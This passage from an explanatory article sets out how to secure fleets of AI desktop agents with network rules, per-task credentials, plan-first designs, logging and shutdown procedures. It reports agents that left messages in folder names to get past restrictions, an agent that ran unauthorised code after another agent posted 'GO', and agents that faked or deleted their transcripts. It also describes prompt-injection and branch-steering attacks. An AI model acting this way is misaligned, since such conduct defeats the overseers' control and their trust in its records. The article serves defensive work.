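They help much less against an instruction hidden in an invoice, such as one to change a supplier's bank details. The agent can make that change in a few clicks in a program it is supposed to use, because single sign-on opens the company's applications without a fresh login for each. The desktop is healthy, the token is genuine, and the account has permission to make the change unless somebody has revoked it. Defender would have to detect that an otherwise ordinary action is harmful.

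When a desktop is released, it returns to its original state, and the service destroys the session's credentials and tokens. The service also quarantines and replaces desktops that failed a health check. The next agent should therefore not find planted files, altered settings or saved logins. But the new bank details stay in the accounting program, and an instruction the agent saved in shared storage will still be there when another session opens the file.

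In the example with 50 desktops, an attacker who controls one session in such a pool should find no administrator signed in and no Microsoft token that opens the other 49. The attack is then limited to about one machine, provided the network has no other route to the rest. The attacker can still reach all the accounts and data that the agent's identity is permitted to use, and resetting desktops does not reduce that access.

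### Network rules for a fleet

If all 50 desktops can connect to each other, the access graph has 50 × 49 = 2,450 edges. Entering invoices requires none of these connections, so the network should block them all. Technicians can repair desktops remotely from one dedicated machine, with rules that let it connect to the desktops but prevent them from starting connections to it.

The company then lists the services that the work requires and blocks everything else. With six services, such as accounting, mail and software updates, 50 × 6 = 300 connections remain. An administrator can check what each of six services is for, but not what each of 2,450 unplanned connections is for. The list needs regular upkeep, because when a supplier moves its portal to a new address, the agent's work stops until somebody updates the list.

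Microsoft's design includes Global Secure Access, which Microsoft says can filter an agent's internet traffic by address and content and block known threats. This filtering doesn't necessarily stop two desktops in the same pool from connecting to each other. A company can test this by trying to connect from one to the other.

Network rules must also cover every program the agent uses. Pluto Security, a security company, examined Cowork, the part of Claude's desktop app that runs tasks in a virtual machine on the user's Mac. The virtual machine has no firewall rules, and its main service runs with full administrator rights, but programs inside it can't open network connections themselves. Their requests go through a program on the Mac, which checks them against a list of approved domains. That list doesn't apply when Claude browses, because it uses the user's own Chrome browser, outside the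 virtual machine, with the user's logins.

The 300 remaining edges all lead to shared services, through which one desktop can affect another. A company that treats these services as trust boundaries checks what goes in as well as what comes out. Its desktops may download from the update server but not upload to it. Each desktop has its own login and cannot see the others' requests. The server offers only packages that an administrator has approved and never fetches a web address at a desktop's request.

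OpenAI's attempt to repair its package service in July shows how thorough these checks have to be. Among other repairs, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request that agents could send, but the agents were soon leaving messages in folder names. If one desktop can create a name that another can list, the two can communicate, even if neither can upload a file.

OpenAI's August 2026 plan gives high-risk workloads no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific tasks. Their code must run in virtual machines. Each sandbox is surrounded by network controls, and the larger cluster has an independent set. OpenAI is adding measures to stop a workload or compromised service from changing either set, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services. OpenAI assumes that an attacker may take over any single machine or service, which is sensible for an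 office fleet too. The plan includes no results from attacks on the new controls. Some of it would also be impractical for an office, because an agent that deals with suppliers usually needs live websites.

### Credentials for one task

An agent restricted to a short list of services can still use the accounting program, where a login may last for months and work for any purpose. A separate program, called a credential broker, issues per-task credentials that expire when the task ends and permit only what the task needs.

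Suppose the clerk asks for one invoice to be entered. The broker checks the request and gives the agent's session a pass, which the accounting server accepts only if all of these conditions hold:

agent = invoice agent, machine = desktop 17, action = create invoice, supplier = 412, time < 10:30

The pass doesn't allow the agent to change the supplier's bank details, so a planted instruction to do so fails. The pass is also tied to one machine, so a thief can't use a copy of it on another desktop. If the agent does 12 tasks a day and each pass lasts 15 minutes, valid passes exist for three hours a day, and an attacker who gets in at night finds none. The pass doesn't stop the agent from entering a false amount on the right invoice, because entering an amount is part of the task.

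Claude's Dispatch feature lets a user send tasks from a phone to a desktop. Pluto Security found that a Dispatch agent's permission to control the screen expires after 30 minutes. The limit is useful, but it doesn't restrict which records the agent can change before then.

Many older desktop programs cannot check this kind of pass. The company can approximate one by creating an account with narrow permissions for each kind of work. The broker signs in to that account before the task, signs out afterward and then changes the password. Signing out is necessary because a window that is already open may keep working after the password changes.

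The broker becomes a valuable target because it can issue passes for the whole fleet. If it grants every request from the controller, an attacker who takes over the controller can get a pass for anything. The broker therefore needs proof of the clerk's request that the controller cannot forge, such as an approval signed on the clerk's own device. It also needs different administrators from the controller's.

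### Making the plan before reading the screen

A per-task credential limits what a misled agent can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use APIs, aims to keep the misleading instruction away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. It uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted content. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to desktop agents, which had seemed unsuited to it because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click.

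The planning model receives only the user's request. Before the agent takes any screenshot, this model writes a complete program with a branch for each situation it expects. When the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as where the "Save" button is or whether a login page is showing. An ordinary interpreter uses the answers to choose between the existing branches. For the invoice, the plan might be to copy the total into the amount field if the accounting program is open, and to stop and tell the clerk if a warning appears.

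Small print may tell the agent to change the bank details, but the program has no branch for doing so, and the model that reads the small print can't add one. Researchers call this control flow integrity, meaning that an outsider cannot add steps to the program or reorder them. The guarantee comes from the system's structure, so it does not depend on how well a model resists injected instructions.

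Writing a plan without seeing the screen requires anticipating many situations. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for tasks with programmed interfaces. Roughly half the steps were for situations that did not arise in a given run.

The protection substantially reduces performance. The researchers tested it on OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks also used in the TClone study. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve normally, the protected version solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The paper's headline figure is the 57%. In an office, somebody would have to recognise the successful attempt and undo any damage from the others. The normal agent was also limited to 15 steps per task, which reduced its score on the whole benchmark to 37.7%, from a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

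The paper also reports that a small model, UI-TARS, improved by 19%, from 24.4% to 29.0% on the whole benchmark, but this compares up to three protected attempts with the model's normal score. On the first attempt, the protected version solved 51 of the 339 automatically scored tasks, while the normal one solved 60. The approach is more attractive on price, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Results depended mainly on the planning model, so better planners may reduce the gap.

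An attacker can still deceive the model that reads the screen. Many plans for web tasks include a step to close a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the steps the plan already contains. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught only some of the false notices. A second model could not identify false notices without also interfering with legitimate work, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past even the strictest check.

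These attack tests covered only browser tasks, but the weakness would matter in the accounting program too, because a click's effect depends on where it lands. If the screen-reading model gives the wrong location for "Save", the planned click may land on "Delete". The researchers left out additional rules on data, partly because such rules are hard to write for clicks. The accounting server could still refuse the deletion if the credential issued for that task did not permit it.

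The tests involved single agents. In a controller, a fixed plan would stop a log entry on a Linux server from creating a new task for the Windows desktop. The controller could still pass results from one task to the next, as UFO3 does, but it could respond to an unexpected result only if the planner had provided for it. If the plan copies a supplier's report into a handover note, it also copies any instruction in the small print, which a colleague's unprotected agent may then follow.

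### Linking a request to an action on another machine

When the operations engineer receives a suspicious email sent from the Windows desktop, an investigator has to trace it back through the device agent and the controller to either a person's request or the machine whose result changed the plan. Each record along the way must contain enough information to find the previous one.

| What the log records | Example | What it tells an investigator |
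|---|---|---|
| Request number, repeated in every later record | R-2041 | Which records belong together |
| Person, and the device they used | The clerk, company phone | Who asked, and from where |
| Controller, plan version and approvals | Plan 3, approved by a manager | Whether the action was part of what somebody approved |
| Task number, and the results it used | T-5, using the log from server 2 | Where a changed instruction came in |
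| Agent identity, session and machine | Invoice agent, session 88, desktop 17 | Which agent acted, and on which desktop |
| Action, and the machine or account it affected | Bank details of supplier 412, accounting server | What changed outside the desktop |
| Time and outcome | 10:14:07, saved | The order of events |

The accounting server usually can't record the request number, because it receives only an ordinary change from a signed-in program, so an investigator has to match records by agent identity and time. If agents use one identity on all 50 desktops at once, the server's log may not show which desktop made the change. Giving each desktop a separate identity helps, and so does synchronising the clocks. If two clocks differ by two minutes and the agent saves a change every ten seconds, about 12 changes could match the same click.

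By Microsoft's description, its service comes close to meeting this list. Microsoft says administrators can trace a request from a person's prompt to the agent's actions, using separate logs for logins, security alerts and data access. Because the person and the agent have separate identities, the logs can show who made the request and who acted on it. The trace may still end when the agent works outside Microsoft's products, for example when it changes a record on a supplier's website.

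Claude's Dispatch sends a message from the phone through Anthropic's servers to the desktop, where a parent agent starts a child agent to do the task. Pluto Security found no field in the local logs that showed whether a message had come from the phone or the desktop. If the agent had copied the customer list, investigators could not have told from those logs whether to examine a stolen phone or ask who had been sitting at the desk. Anthropic may have added the field since Pluto examined Dispatch. A company can check its own version by sending one harmless task from each device and comparing the records.

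Pluto also found that the child agents' records stayed on the disk after the user deleted the session, in files that any program on the machine could read. These records might help an investigator, but a thief could also learn a lot from them.

A device agent should accept an approval only if a program outside the model confirms which person gave it and for which task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

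The machine that does the work is also a poor place to keep the only copy of the record. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agents in OpenAI's tests faked parts of their transcripts and found ways to edit or delete them. The company can send each entry immediately to a server that accepts additions but no changes. That protects entries after they arrive, but an agent that can falsify an entry before it leaves the desktop can still mislead an investigator. Investigators can check the entries against records from the accounting server and the network, which the desktop doesn't write.

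### Stopping the fleet

Closing the controller prevents it from sending new tasks, but the device agents may finish the ones they already have. Subagents may keep their own copies of a planted instruction, and a scheduled check may start work again an hour later. Stolen credentials and any accounts that agents have created still work. If an attacker has found another way to send tasks, as the flaw in UFO3 allowed, the device agents may keep working as if the controller were still running.

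A company therefore needs a procedure that reaches every part of the system. A reasonable order is:

1. **Halt dispatch.** The controller stops sending tasks, and each device agent refuses new ones, including those in its queue and on its schedule.
2. **Withdraw credentials.** An administrator disables the agents' identities, cancels the tokens already issued and ends open sessions in the programs they used. The administrator also looks for accounts and keys that agents created.
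3. **Cut network paths.** The network blocks the affected desktops from everything except the log server and the tools that responders need.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Responders copy the desktops' memory and disks, the controller's plans and the contents of shared services.
5. **Reset.** The company restores desktops and shared services from clean copies, issues new credentials and restarts a few machines before the rest.

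Responders should halt dispatch first because it is quick and keeps the problem from growing while they do the rest. Withdrawing credentials before visiting individual desktops saves time. If a technician needs three minutes to disconnect each desktop by hand, the fiftieth stays active for almost two and a half hours, whereas disabling a shared identity affects all 50 at once. If agents are already attacking another company, responders should cut the network immediately, even if the credentials have to wait.

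Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through an update may leave a desktop that won't start, and one stopped halfway through a batch of payments may leave the accounts department unsure which payments were sent. The logs should let the company finish or reverse such work, which is another reason to keep the log server connected.

Responders must preserve evidence before a desktop is reset, which takes some preparation in a cloud pool. In Windows 365 for Agents, a session can end because the agent finishes, the session is idle too long or a policy terminates it, and the desktop is then due for a reset. An emergency stop that ends every session could therefore erase files and close programs that responders need to examine. The company should find out beforehand whether it can isolate a Cloud PC without releasing it, and should send important logs elsewhere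 either way.

OpenAI's first response in July included several of these steps, such as preserving the package service's storage and revoking the agents' credentials, but the agents had a new message board within days. A clean restart does little good if the agents can do the same thing again, so restoring the service should require first explaining how the incident began.

OpenAI's new procedures are also meant to speed up the response. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default in these cases is now to pause, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue.

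A group of agents can still do a lot in thirty minutes. In its first three hours, the July message board averaged about 200 messages every half hour. As of August, OpenAI was still developing a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert, and tools to stop all work of one type or by one kind of agent across the company. False alarms may stop useful work, but an office can limit the disruption by pausing one group of agents instead of the whole fleet.

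The company has also changed its training to put more emphasis on rewarding agents that recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop. It is building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. If this works, fewer incidents will require a shutdown. A company that rents the models can't verify the training, but it can give its agents an easy way to report that a task is impossible.

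### What a fleet adds to the safeguards for one machine

In August 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with single agents and systems of several agents as separate cases. Its 2020 guidance on zero trust already covered part of the problem. Under zero trust, a computer gets no special access just because it is on the company's network. Microsoft also cites this principle for its agent service.

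On a single Windows machine, the operating system may provide much of the containment a company needs. Microsoft introduced Execution Containers at its 2026 developer conference to limit what an agent can access and do. A fleet needs the same limits on each desktop, plus controls on everything the desktops share. The middle column of the table assumes a dedicated machine whose accounts have limited permissions. If that machine is signed in as an administrator of the other 49 machines, it also needs the measures in the right-hand column.

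| Safeguard | Enough for one dedicated machine | What a fleet adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account for the agent, separate from the user's | A separate identity for each agent, and a list of the machines it may use |
| Credentials | Few saved logins, with narrow permissions | Passes for one task and one machine, and no shared administrator password |
| Network | A short list of approved addresses, enforced outside the agent | No traffic between desktops, and checks on what each shared service stores, fetches and passes on |
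| Untrusted content | Checks on the content the agent reads and on the actions it takes | Checks on results from other machines before they change a plan |
| Approval | A person confirms irreversible actions | Staged release, caps, and a second approval for fleet-wide commands |
| Logs | A record of each action that the agent can't edit | One request number from the person to the affected machine, synchronised clocks and a separate log server |
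| Recovery | A snapshot from before the task | Clean copies of the controller and shared services as well as the desktops |
| Stopping | Switching off the machine and ending its online sessions | A rehearsed order for dispatch, credentials, network, evidence and reset, with a named person who may start it |
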